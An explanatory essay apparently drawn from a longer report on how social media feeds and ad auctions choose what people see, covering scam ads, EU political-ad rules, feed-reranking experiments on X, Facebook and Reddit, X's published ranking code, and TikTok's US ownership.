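Advertisers can instead split their budget between a campaign for men and another for women. Imana and colleagues found that this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, and at lower cost. Corpus and Koenecke tried it on Google with the small-business ads, and men's share of showings in the click campaign fell from 55.0% to 52.2%. But it cost more than not splitting the budget, and it excluded everyone whose gender Google had not inferred. A version that included those people was cheaper but reduced men's share only to 54.7%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. An agency with a fixed budget may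 therefore have to choose between reaching a more balanced audience and reaching more people.

### Political microtargeting and scam ads

Advertisers with worse aims can use the same tools that help a health agency find its audience. Microtargeting means aiming messages at narrow groups, often using personal data. Ali and colleagues cite reports that Trump's 2016 campaign used it to discourage young women and Black voters from voting, and evidence that Russian organisations used Facebook's tools to interfere in the same election. Microtargeting also makes it harder for opponents to answer a message, because they may never see it.

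In late 2019 Twitter banned political ads, and Google announced tighter limits on how campaigns could target them. Ellen Weintraub, who chaired the US Federal Election Commission, had argued for limits on targeting so that a broad public could hear political messages and respond. Such limits can prevent a campaign from deliberately singling out a group, but Ali and colleagues' results show that they don't ensure that a wide range of people see its message. When a campaign has to choose a broad audience, the platform has more freedom to decide who within it sees the ad.

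Scammers can use the ad auction to reach people they mean to harm. In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. In one document, Meta estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. According to the documents, people who clicked on scam ads were likely to see more of them, because the system personalises ads to users' interests.

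This happens because a click on an ad for a fake investment scheme raises the estimated chance that the same person will click on another, which raises the total value of similar ads in the auction formula. A person who has just shown signs of being easy to deceive becomes a better target. A click from an interested customer usually benefits both the shop and the customer, but scam ads do more harm when the system is better at finding people who will respond.

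According to Reuters, Meta banned advertisers only when its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. When the software was less certain, Meta charged suspected advertisers more to win ad auctions. This was meant to discourage them, but it also brought in money from those who paid. In early 2025, the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue. This resembles the News Feed's launch rule, which blocked safety measures that reduced engagement too much. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called the 10% figure rough and too inclusive, disputed that the 0.15% was a hard limit, and said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by more than half in 18 months.

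### The EU regulation on political advertising

The European Union's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It covers ads by or for political actors, and messages from anyone else that are designed and likely to influence an election, a referendum or the making of laws. Each ad must carry a label that identifies it as political and names its sponsor. It must also come with information about how much the sponsor paid, which vote the ad concerns and whether it uses targeting.

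The regulation restricts delivery as well as targeting. A platform may use personal data to decide who sees a political ad online only if it collected the data from the person concerned and that person has given separate, explicit consent for this use. It may not profile people using sensitive data such as their ethnicity, religion or political opinions. In the three months before a vote, sponsors from outside the EU may not buy ads about it. Fines can reach 6% of a company's annual worldwide turnover.

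Unlike limits on targeting alone, these rules also apply when the platform, rather than the advertiser, chooses the audience. An auction that predicts each person's interest from their past behaviour would be difficult to run for users who have not consented.

Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political ads in the EU before the rules took effect, citing legal uncertainty and the difficulty of complying. Meta made a similar announcement in July 2025, calling the requirements unworkable, and stopped selling political, electoral and social issue ads in the EU in October. Both companies still let politicians and others post about politics for free.

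*Fifty Shades of Greenwashing* (2025) notes that all of Meta's lists of social issues include environmental politics, so Meta's ban covers climate campaigns by charities and companies as well as ads by political parties. Groups that want to inform people about a proposed climate law have lost one of the cheapest ways to reach those who don't already follow them.

The withdrawal ended skewed delivery of paid ads on Meta's platforms, but it also left parties more dependent on unpaid posts, which the feed ranks by predicted engagement. A party can no longer pay extra to reach voters who disagree with it, as it could in the ad auction, and a new party with few followers has less chance of being seen at all. The withdrawal also limits outside research. Bär and colleagues relied on Meta's public archive, which records the age and gender of the people who see each political ad. Unpaid posts have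 no equivalent record, so researchers cannot repeat the study for a later European election while the ban lasts.

Bär and colleagues discuss less drastic options, such as showing a political ad to random members of the audience its sponsor has selected, or holding separate auctions for political and commercial ads. Random delivery would remove the platform's prediction of who is likely to respond, so parties would get fewer clicks for their money. With separate auctions, parties would no longer have to outbid shops for the same people, but the skew would remain if the platform still ranked political ads by predicted response.

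## Experiments that give existing feeds a different objective

Engineers can change what a feed's ranking optimizes for without changing its posts or users. Platforms have long done this to reduce clickbait and abuse. Since about 2023, outside researchers have also tested alternative objectives on X, Facebook and Reddit, mostly without the companies' help.

### Values engineering

Stray and colleagues (2021) call the platforms' usual method "values engineering". Designers identify a problem, people label examples of it, and a classifier learns from the labels to recognise new cases. Engineers then use the classifier's output to change the ranking.

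Ranking by predicted clicks had encouraged clickbait, which was one of the first problems that platforms treated this way. Yahoo and Facebook first used simple measures, such as how long people stayed on a page before returning to the feed. Facebook also compared a post's clicks with its shares. These measures captured clickbait poorly, so Facebook and the news app Flipboard trained classifiers on examples that people had labelled. Stray and colleagues report that the classifiers work better than hand-designed measures alone, and attribute this to the larger amount of human feedback and the more flexible model.

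The ranking formula can include the classifier's estimate as another term. Suppose one article has an engagement score of 0.30 and a 90% chance of being clickbait, while another has a score of 0.20 and a 10% chance. If the formula subtracts 0.2 times the chance of clickbait, the scores become 0.12 and 0.18, and the second article moves ahead. The labels identify which articles are clickbait, but someone at the company still has to choose the weight of 0.2, which determines how much engagement the company will give up to avoid clickbait.

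Platforms can add survey answers to the formula in the same way. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, a report on a 2020 workshop, explains that Facebook asks some users whether a post was "worth your time". Platforms usually train a model on such answers to predict everyone else's, as YouTube does with its star ratings.

Stray and colleagues' main criticism is that platforms have seldom involved users or anyone else affected. Designers tend to notice and fix problems that affect them and their friends, and they define each problem according to their own moral views. They also work on one problem at a time, and each can take months or years. As an alternative, Stray and colleagues describe a food-donation service whose drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped to build a model of their own preferences. The service then used the models' votes to match deliveries. Participants considered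 the result fairer, and it distributed food better. But nobody has shown that this would work for a feed with a billion users who have much less in common.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do (revealed preferences) more than what people say they want (stated preferences), because people may predict their own behaviour badly or tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear. Engagement ranking also relies on revealed preferences. If it serves people well, they should say they want to see the posts it selects.

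Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one for 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets each person's ranked feed would have shown. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed, to separate the effect of the ranking from the person's choice of whom to follow. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

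| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with newest-first (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

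Users only slightly preferred the ranked tweets to the newest ones overall, but they preferred the newest political tweets to the ranked ones. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spend more time on the service with the ranked feed.

The researchers then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring of about twenty tweets. This selection was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's. The users chose its objective in the sense that their answers determined the ranking, though the researchers chose the question. Nobody used the simulated feed, so the study couldn't measure how much engagement it would lose.

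Replies may explain part of the gap between what people want and what their feeds show them. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American X users about their values, such as caring, tradition and conformity, and measured which values the posts in their feeds expressed. On a scale from −1 to +1, the correlation between users' own values and those expressed in posts was +0.30 for posts by accounts they followed, but −0.15 for posts the feed promoted. For promoted posts, the correlation was −0.23 among Democrats and −0.04 among Republicans, though it was slightly positive among Republicans when the researchers repeated the study.

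People mostly liked and reposted what matched their values. The posts they replied to matched less well, and Democrats on average replied to posts that went against their values, presumably to argue. According to documentation from 2023, the feed gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so it may have counted arguments as interest. If so, X could bring the feed closer to people's stated values just by lowering the weight on replies. But the data on individual engagement came from only 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs a causal test.

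### Moving hostile posts down the feed

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that changed what people saw in their feeds. Affective polarisation is hostility toward supporters of the opposing party, as distinct from disagreement over policy. The experiment involved 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer of 2024, shortly before and after Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race and an assassination attempt on Donald Trump.

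Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the feed before it appeared and sent it to the researchers' server. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) explains how other researchers can build such tools without a platform's cooperation. A language model scored each political post on eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile. The researchers chose this objective without input from participants, taking the eight attitudes from an earlier large experiment on threats to democracy.

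*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that hostile posts made up about 11% of what participants saw before the change. After one group had used a normal feed for three days, the extension moved these posts far down their feeds for a week, so they saw 91% fewer than a control group. In a parallel experiment, the extension added hostile posts from other participants' feeds to another group's feeds, so that group saw 23% more than its own control group.

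People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 points warmer toward the other party than the control group (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw more of them felt 2.5 points colder (0.2 to 4.8). Both intervals come close to zero, but opposite changes in the feed produced opposite effects, so chance is a less likely explanation. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of rising polarisation in the United States. Seeing fewer hostile posts also reduced anger and sadness while people were using X, but not in the survey afterwards.

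The two versions of the paper differ on engagement. The earlier one found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. According to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, the published version reports that people shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, but engaged with a slightly higher share of what they saw. The change therefore seems to have hurt X, though apparently only a little.

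### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest independent test so far, which used a browser extension to re-rank Facebook, Reddit and X for 9,386 American adults from September 2024 to February 2025. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives. Three came from a competition in which expert judges assessed designs submitted by researchers. The research team chose the other two, which used software and some funding from Google's Jigsaw unit.

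| Ranking | What it did | Who chose it | Effect on affective polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Research team | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults and moral outrage | Research team | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives defied expectations | Competition | Not significant |
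| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both parties to value | Competition | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible and politically varied sources | Competition | −0.044 |

Across all five rankings, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100. Stray and colleagues compare this with Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1 points, but the two results are less similar than they look. The 2.1 points count only warmth toward the other party, while part of the 1.5 points in the Challenge came from people feeling cooler toward their own.

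The Challenge's effect is small and could be due to chance. It was significant at the 5% level, but the team tested ten main outcomes, so at least one false positive was fairly likely. However, all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction, and other experiments that changed feed content had found reductions of a similar size. Earlier tests of chronological ranking during the 2020 election had found no effect, but chronological feeds don't select posts by their content, as the new rankings did.

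Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but time on X rose by 0.32 minutes. The team has no explanation for this pattern, but the rise on X suggests that X's ranking was not maximizing use, at least on desktop computers. Diverse Approval was an exception and reduced time on X.

Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.038 standard deviations), mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. These two rankings may have displaced posts that people valued. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* adds that the team hardly tested the rankings on users beforehand, and that news about the other side may be depressing. The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic ranking did not significantly worsen people's experience and also raised their trust in others, so it seems the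 most promising of the five.

Add News was meant to improve people's knowledge of the news. It did not measurably do so, but it did reduce polarisation. None of the rankings had a detectable effect on well-being, empathy for the other party or support for political violence.

William Brady led a separate experiment, published in *Nature*, on the social network Bluesky. It lasted for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. Northwestern University (2026) reports that feeds ranked by engagement increased moral outrage and gave people a less accurate sense of social norms. A feed that diversified its content reduced exposure to toxic posts without making the platform less enjoyable.

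### A publisher's target for the news

A news publisher may care less about the tone of each article than about the overall mix. NAILS, the method proposed in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, lets a publisher set a target share for each category and adjusts an existing recommender without retraining it:

new probability ∝ old probability × (category's target share / category's current share)

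The old probability is the model's estimate of how likely a reader is to choose an article. The symbol ∝ means the program rescales the results so they add up to 100%. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how far to move from the old ranking to the new one.

Suppose crime has 30% of the total probability across all readers, opinion has 5% and sport has 65%. The publisher wants 20%, 15% and 65%. The program multiplies crime articles by 2/3 and opinion articles by 3, and leaves sport alone. For two readers who can each choose among three articles, the result is:

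| Article | Reader A, before | Reader A, after | Reader B, before | Reader B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 60% | 36% | 80% | 64% |
| Opinion | 15% | 41% | 5% | 18% |
| Sport | 25% | 23% | 15% | 18% |

Reader A now sees the opinion piece first, while Reader B, who likes crime stories more, still sees the crime story first. The publisher changes the mix for everyone, but each reader's tastes still affect the order.

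The researchers, some of whom work for the publisher of the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet*, tested NAILS on the newspaper's records of more than a million readers, but not on live readers. One target gave every category an equal share, and the other copied the mix of articles that editors had made available for recommendation. The researchers treated that mix as an approximation of what editors wanted, but it is a rough one because editors may already have had clicks in mind.

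The recommender was slightly better at predicting which articles people had clicked on when its target was the editors' mix, and generally worse when the target was equal shares. When the program picked the highest-scoring articles, individual readers' top tens remained far from the editors' mix. An older method, CaliRec, got much closer for each reader, but NAILS came closer across all readers' recommendations combined. NAILS is also faster because it doesn't have to build each list step by step. The test can't show how people would respond to articles they had never seen, or whether they would keep coming back to a site with a different mix.

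### Instructions in users' own words

Users can also set at least part of the objective themselves. On 13 October 2026 Meta announced Facebook controls that let people describe their interests and give feedback in ordinary language, which a language model interprets. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) reports that recommendations can change within the same session. It is easier to ask for fewer disaster videos but continued coverage from a local newspaper in a sentence than through a menu.

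Facebook combines these instructions with its existing signals, so it is unclear what happens when a person's later behaviour conflicts with an instruction. Suppose a feed subtracts 0.3 from the score of every disaster video after a user asks for fewer of them. Disaster videos have a predicted engagement of 0.4, so they now score 0.1 and rank below other videos, which score 0.2. During a flood, the user watches several disaster videos to the end. Their predicted engagement rises to 0.6 and their score to 0.3, so they return to the top even though the user never withdrew the instruction.

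Watch time looks the same whether the user's interests have changed or the user is giving in to the habit that prompted the instruction. Trattner proposes that if someone explicitly pauses or removes a topic, the platform should respect this for the stated period, whatever the person watches. If someone only asks to see less of a topic, the platform could still adapt to what they watch. Searches and followed accounts would be unaffected, so someone who had excluded disaster videos could still find a flood warning from a local newspaper. Auditors could check whether excluded topics came back early.

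Such a rule would determine which signal takes priority, but not whether it should. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray and colleagues ask whether a platform may, or even must, ignore a request for dieting videos from someone who appears to have an eating disorder. Always following instructions would harm this person, but overriding them whenever the platform thought it knew better would make the control meaningless.

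Controls also go mostly unused. Platform staff at the Partnership on AI's workshop said only 1% or 2% of their users ever adjusted one. Plain language may raise that number, but most people will probably still get the default ranking. A platform also can't judge a control by whether users like it, because research that Stray and colleagues cite found that even controls with no effect can make people more satisfied.

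### Stated preferences and one-sided feeds

A feed that gives people what they ask for may show them only their own side. In the simulated Twitter feed, hostility fell almost entirely because readers saw fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The simulated feed also did no better than Twitter's at improving people's opinion of their opponents.

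Milli and colleagues reply that they had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, roughly half of them selected for engagement. People might welcome polite posts from the other side if the pool included some. The researchers also tried choosing the less hostile tweets, instead of choosing at random, when several had the same stated value. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side, but the feed was no longer based purely on users' stated preferences because the researchers had added an objective of their own.

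Earlier research on Facebook found the opposite for race and religion, where ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own group. People may therefore favor their own political side more deliberately than their own race or religion, in which case asking them to reflect would not remove the preference.

### Whose judgement a classifier applies

A classifier applies its makers' judgement, including their mistakes, to every post. Stray and colleagues (2021) note that models of "toxic" language, such as Jigsaw's, can misclassify posts in ways biased by race and gender. Some categories are contestable even when the classifier works perfectly. Piccardi and colleagues' list includes opposition to bipartisanship, but a voter can reasonably oppose a particular compromise.

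The researchers have partial answers. Their rule moved a post only if it expressed at least four of the eight attitudes, so opposing a compromise was not enough. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that they reordered posts without removing any because of concerns about censorship. But a post loses most of its audience if few people scroll far enough to see it, and about three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience.

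Engagement ranking also applies someone's judgement, through its weights, so keeping the existing feed doesn't avoid the problem. But a feed designed to reduce hostility differs in that it succeeds by changing how users feel about other people, which is the kind of influence that worries researchers when a recommender learns it by accident. Participants in these trials had agreed to take part in research, whereas a platform that introduced such a ranking would be changing the political feelings of people who had not. Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive, not to eliminate it or enforce agreement. That aim is defensible, but it would be easier to justify if users could see the objective and decline it.

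### How producers would adapt

Like the 2020 election experiments, these trials changed too few feeds to affect what anyone wrote. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that people who post also learn from ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes the information available to everyone.

Stray and colleagues (2026) think that such adaptation would strengthen their results. If a platform rewarded constructive posts in every user's feed, politicians and journalists would have a reason to write more of them, and users who became less polarised would share less polarising material. A larger effect is also plausible because the trial could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

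Producers could also adapt in ways that weaken the measure. Jigsaw's software recognises compassion and reasoning from the wording of a post. Once reach depends on the software's scores, a campaign can keep its attack and add a sympathetic opening sentence. Facebook's formula for meaningful interactions seemed reasonable to its designers until publishers and political parties learned what it rewarded. Only a trial that covers most producers in a country or community could show which effect is larger, and outsiders can't run one through a browser extension.

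### Whether platforms would lose users

Most platforms earn money from advertising, so even a small loss of viewing time matters to them. In the trials, viewing time fell on Facebook and Reddit, and probably fell slightly in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X. It rose on X in the longer Challenge trial, so a loss isn't inevitable.

Evidence from inside the companies is more favourable over longer periods. At both Facebook and YouTube, demoting clickbait or tabloid-style content reduced activity at first but increased it later. Milli and colleagues also report that the 18 experts at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop agreed that ranking partly by survey answers can improve user retention. These cases come from leaks and people in the industry, who may remember the successes better than the failures. They also concern clickbait and dissatisfaction, which people eventually notice and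 resent. Users may never use a platform more because it makes them less hostile to their opponents, and in the Challenge they liked the result slightly less.

The kind of feed studied so far is also becoming less common. The Prosocial Design Network's *Prosocial Design After Social Media* (2026) cites a Meta court filing in which posts from friends and followed accounts take up only 17% of people's time on Facebook and 7% on Instagram. Most of the rest goes to recommended videos from strangers. Classifiers that judge the wording of political posts may work less well on these videos, and users make fewer choices of their own in such feeds, so researchers have less to use as a comparison.

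Some members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are now building GreenEarth, open-source software for creating feeds on Bluesky and related apps. Users will be able to choose a feed with a different objective or make one. This avoids having to persuade a company to give up engagement, but people who seek out a less hostile feed may be the ones who need it least.

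## X and TikTok: the same feed under new owners

A feed's purpose can change when its owner does, even if the software stays the same. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and renamed it X the following July. In January 2026, a joint venture controlled mainly by American investors took over TikTok's recommender in the United States. Critics have accused both sets of owners of using their feeds for political ends.

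Showing that a feed favours one political side does not prove that its new owner tilted it. The feed may have favoured that side before the sale, or it may have changed for reasons unrelated to the new owner. There is good evidence that X's feed has a political tilt, but much weaker evidence about the cause. Nobody has yet shown that TikTok's new owners changed the politics of its feed.

### What X's published code shows

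Twitter published much of its feed's code in March 2023. As the Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out, the release lacked the trained models, the user data and most of the code for training classifiers that detect rule-breaking posts. Engineers often change the weights in the ranking formula and store them outside the code, so Twitter published them in a separate file.

The release did reveal changes that served the new owner's business. Under Musk, anyone could buy a subscription that came with the blue checkmark, which had previously identified notable accounts. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that the 2023 code multiplied the scores of subscribers' posts by 4 for users who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. In a follower's feed, a subscriber's post with a score of 0.10 would rise to 0.40 and rank above a non-subscriber's post with a score of 0.35.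 The multiplier alone does not show how many more people saw the post, since that also depends on the competing posts. The code also had settings for filtering out posts from "competitor" accounts and websites.

Other parts of the code attracted more attention but are weaker evidence. Tsai's *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* quotes labels that recorded whether a post's author was Musk, a Republican or a Democrat. Robison (2023) reports in *Elon Musk's open-source Twitter code is 'completely dishonest' and akin to misinformation* that the company said it used the labels only for measurement, and that Musk said he had not known about them. Such a label would let engineers check whether a change had reduced Musk's audience, but it does not increase that audience by itself.

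Bekavac and Mayer examined the next major release, from 2025, which had about 615,000 lines of code. They started with the finished feed and traced each decision back to the code and data behind it. They found 13 points where running code depended on something X had not published. For example, the release set all 30 ranking weights to zero, and X kept the real values elsewhere. The explicit boosts for subscribers had been removed or no longer ran, but the ranking model still used an author's verification status, though the effect is unknown.

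The 2025 release also added labels from Grok, the language model made by Musk's company xAI. When X turns this feature on, Grok attaches 13 labels to each post. Some feed into the ranking model or into filters for spam, violence, gore and adult content. One marks whether a post leans left or right. According to a comment in the code, this label does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. However, X can log how many left-wing and right-wing posts it has shown each user, and it is not clear from the release what X does with those logs.

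X's code release does not define labels such as "spam" and "low quality". X could therefore change which posts count as low quality by rewriting Grok's instructions, and outsiders could not detect the change by reading the published ranking code. There is no evidence that X has done this for political reasons.

In January 2026 X released the code for its newer, Grok-based ranking system. X says it has removed every hand-designed input and most hand-written rules, although the system still retrieves authors' verification status. X said it withheld the weights for security reasons. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the code "redacted" and said nobody could use it for a real audit.

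X published the weights in August 2026, along with more of its filters. This made the published code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X also began letting some users download the labels it had applied to their accounts and posts. The company said it wanted to let people judge for themselves whether the system was fair, according to a statement quoted by Social Media Today.

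X's new weights seem to favor sharing most. Social Media Today cites a Business Insider analysis in which copying a post's link is worth about 20 points, or 40 times as much as a like, and a reply is worth about 5. That makes a reply worth roughly 10 likes, compared with 27 in 2023. In Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026), Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, says the company knew that angry replies led people to see more infuriating posts. In July it multiplied the weight on predicted replies by 15 for friends' posts, which he says greatly reduced the problem, though Engadget's writer had not noticed an improvement.

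The August release answers many of the earlier complaints, but outsiders still cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes.

### Musk's own posts

The most specific allegation about Musk's posts came in February 2023, before any of these releases. The newsletter Platformer reported that engineers had multiplied the scores of his posts by 1,000 after one post drew fewer views than a post by President Biden. Musk denied that the company had boosted his posts above normal levels.

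*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* compared real users' ranked feeds with the chronological feeds they would have seen at the same moment, using data from before Twitter became X. The 2025 study found that ranking concentrated attention on fewer accounts and gave Musk a disproportionate share. A secret boost would produce this result, but so could an ordinary engagement formula, because Musk had an enormous following and his posts drew many responses.

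The same difficulty affects political bias. In simplified form, the views that each side receives depend on three things:

right's views / left's views = (ratio of posts) × (ratio of predicted engagement per post) × (ratio of any deliberate adjustment)

Suppose right-wing posts get 1.5 times as many views as left-wing posts. Right-wing users may have written 1.5 times as many posts, their posts may have drawn 1.5 times as much engagement, or the company may have multiplied their posts' ranking scores. An outsider who sees only the feed would see the same ratio in all three cases. Counting posts can test the first explanation, but it is harder to tell whether the cause is engagement or a change to the scores. The model learns from responses to posts it has already shown, so the effect of an adjustment the company has since removed could remain in the data and look like public interest.

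Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic, two Australian researchers, studied whether the visibility of Musk's posts changed suddenly around 13 July 2024, when he endorsed Donald Trump for president. According to a summary quoted by a reader on Slashdot, views of his posts rose by 138% and reposts by 238%. Another reader objected that the endorsement was huge news and would have drawn attention without any change to the ranking. A gunman had also tried to assassinate Trump that day. The study therefore cannot identify what caused the increase.

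Audits with automated accounts avoid some of these problems because researchers control what each account follows and does. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) ran 120 such accounts on X for six weeks before the election and found that new accounts saw more right-leaning content by default. But the study had no equivalent data from before Musk's purchase or his endorsement, so it could not show that either caused the tilt.

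Some of the tilt seems to predate Musk's purchase of Twitter. For *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), the company compared its ranked feed with the chronological feeds of nearly two million randomly chosen accounts. Ranking increased the reach of the mainstream right more than that of the mainstream left in six of seven countries. Nobody has suggested that Twitter's managers at the time wanted to help conservatives, so an engagement objective can evidently favour one side without anyone intending it.

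Audits also differ on the direction of the effect. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that X's ranking showed people less news than a chronological feed and may have made the news they saw more politically moderate.

### The 2023 experiment on X

The best evidence about how X's feed affects political views comes from a randomised experiment reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited American users through the polling company YouGov in the summer of 2023 and paid them to use either the ranked feed or the chronological one, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. They did not need X's cooperation because X already let users choose between the two feeds. The final sample had 4,965 people, of whom 76% had previously used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one.

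The researchers could therefore test the effect of switching feeds in both directions. They grouped people by the feed they had been using, chronological or ranked, and within each group compared those assigned to switch with those assigned to stay. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

| Outcome | Switching ranking on | Switching ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
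| Gave priority to issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second column are. Switching ranking on moved people's combined answers about policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The effect seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely changed. Neither switching ranking on nor switching it off affected party loyalty or hostility toward the other party.

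A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the ranked feed and liberal posts about 3% more common. Posts by political activists were 27% more common, while posts by news organisations were 58% less common. Posts in the ranked feed had almost five times as many likes on average, as one would expect from a system that predicts engagement.

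Gauthier and colleagues think switching ranking off had no effect because people keep following the accounts that ranking introduced them to. Participants who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. If they had turned ranking off at the end, their feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched.

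This is a plausible explanation, but the experiment didn't turn the algorithmic feed on and then off for the same people. The two groups differed from the start, because using the chronological feed required a deliberate choice. The people who had chosen it were older and better educated on average. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but the groups may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure, such as a desire for control.

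If the explanation is right, it changes how to interpret the 2020 election experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which switched ranking off and found no effect on political attitudes. Participants' chronological feeds may already have reflected years of ranked recommendations, so a chronological feed would be a poor neutral baseline for anyone who has used a ranked one.

Measuring effects on individuals may also miss changes in the wider debate. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that a chronological feed would make political discussion on X less segregated, because users would spread their attention more evenly over the prominent accounts they already engage with. This could happen even if nobody's opinions changed.

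The experiment shows that X's feed moved some users' opinions to the right, but not that Musk designed it to. It took place a year before he endorsed Trump and did not compare X with Twitter under its previous owners. The ranking may have promoted conservative activists simply because their posts drew more responses. The effect on users is the same either way, but removing a deliberate boost would not help if the engagement objective caused the tilt.

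### Who controls TikTok's recommender in the United States

TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, had to give up control of the app's US operation or face a ban. In January 2026 it completed a deal that created TikTok USDS Joint Venture. According to Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga*, the software company Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX each own 15%. ByteDance is the largest shareholder with 19.9%, and other investors own the rest. Gordon (2026) notes in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal* that the arrangement looks much like one ByteDance had proposed years earlier.

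The deal divides control of the app. Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026) explains that the joint venture is responsible for data security and content moderation, while TikTok's existing US companies keep advertising and online shopping. According to an announcement published by Silver Lake, the joint venture will also retrain, test and update the recommender using American users' data and keep it in Oracle's cloud. One company therefore trains the feed, while others earn money from the attention it attracts. The public documents do not make clear which company decides what the recommender should maximise.

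It is also unclear who owns the recommender. In September 2025, White House officials said Oracle would license a copy of it, according to the Associated Press's *Larry Ellison's Oracle set to spearhead U.S. oversight of TikTok algorithm* (2025). Open Terms Archive argues that Oracle can inspect the recommender but can't independently change how it works, or block updates from ByteDance's technology.

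Retraining also makes political interference harder to detect. A model trained only on Americans' behaviour may recommend different videos from one trained on a wider population, even if its objective stays the same. A change in the feed after January 2026 could therefore be a side effect of retraining.

### What researchers have found since the transfer

Within days of the deal, users complained that TikTok was blocking or hiding videos critical of Trump and of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Many suspected that Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison, who has ties to Trump, was responsible. TikTok denied making any such change and blamed a server outage.

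*Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (Good Authority, 2026) tested the censorship claims by counting public posts that contained particular keywords. The number of posts about ICE and about Alex Pretti, a protester shot in Minneapolis, fell almost to zero on 25 January. So did the number of posts containing "recipe" and "oscar", and all recovered soon afterwards. Views followed a similar pattern. A political filter would not have removed posts about recipes, so the outage is the better explanation.

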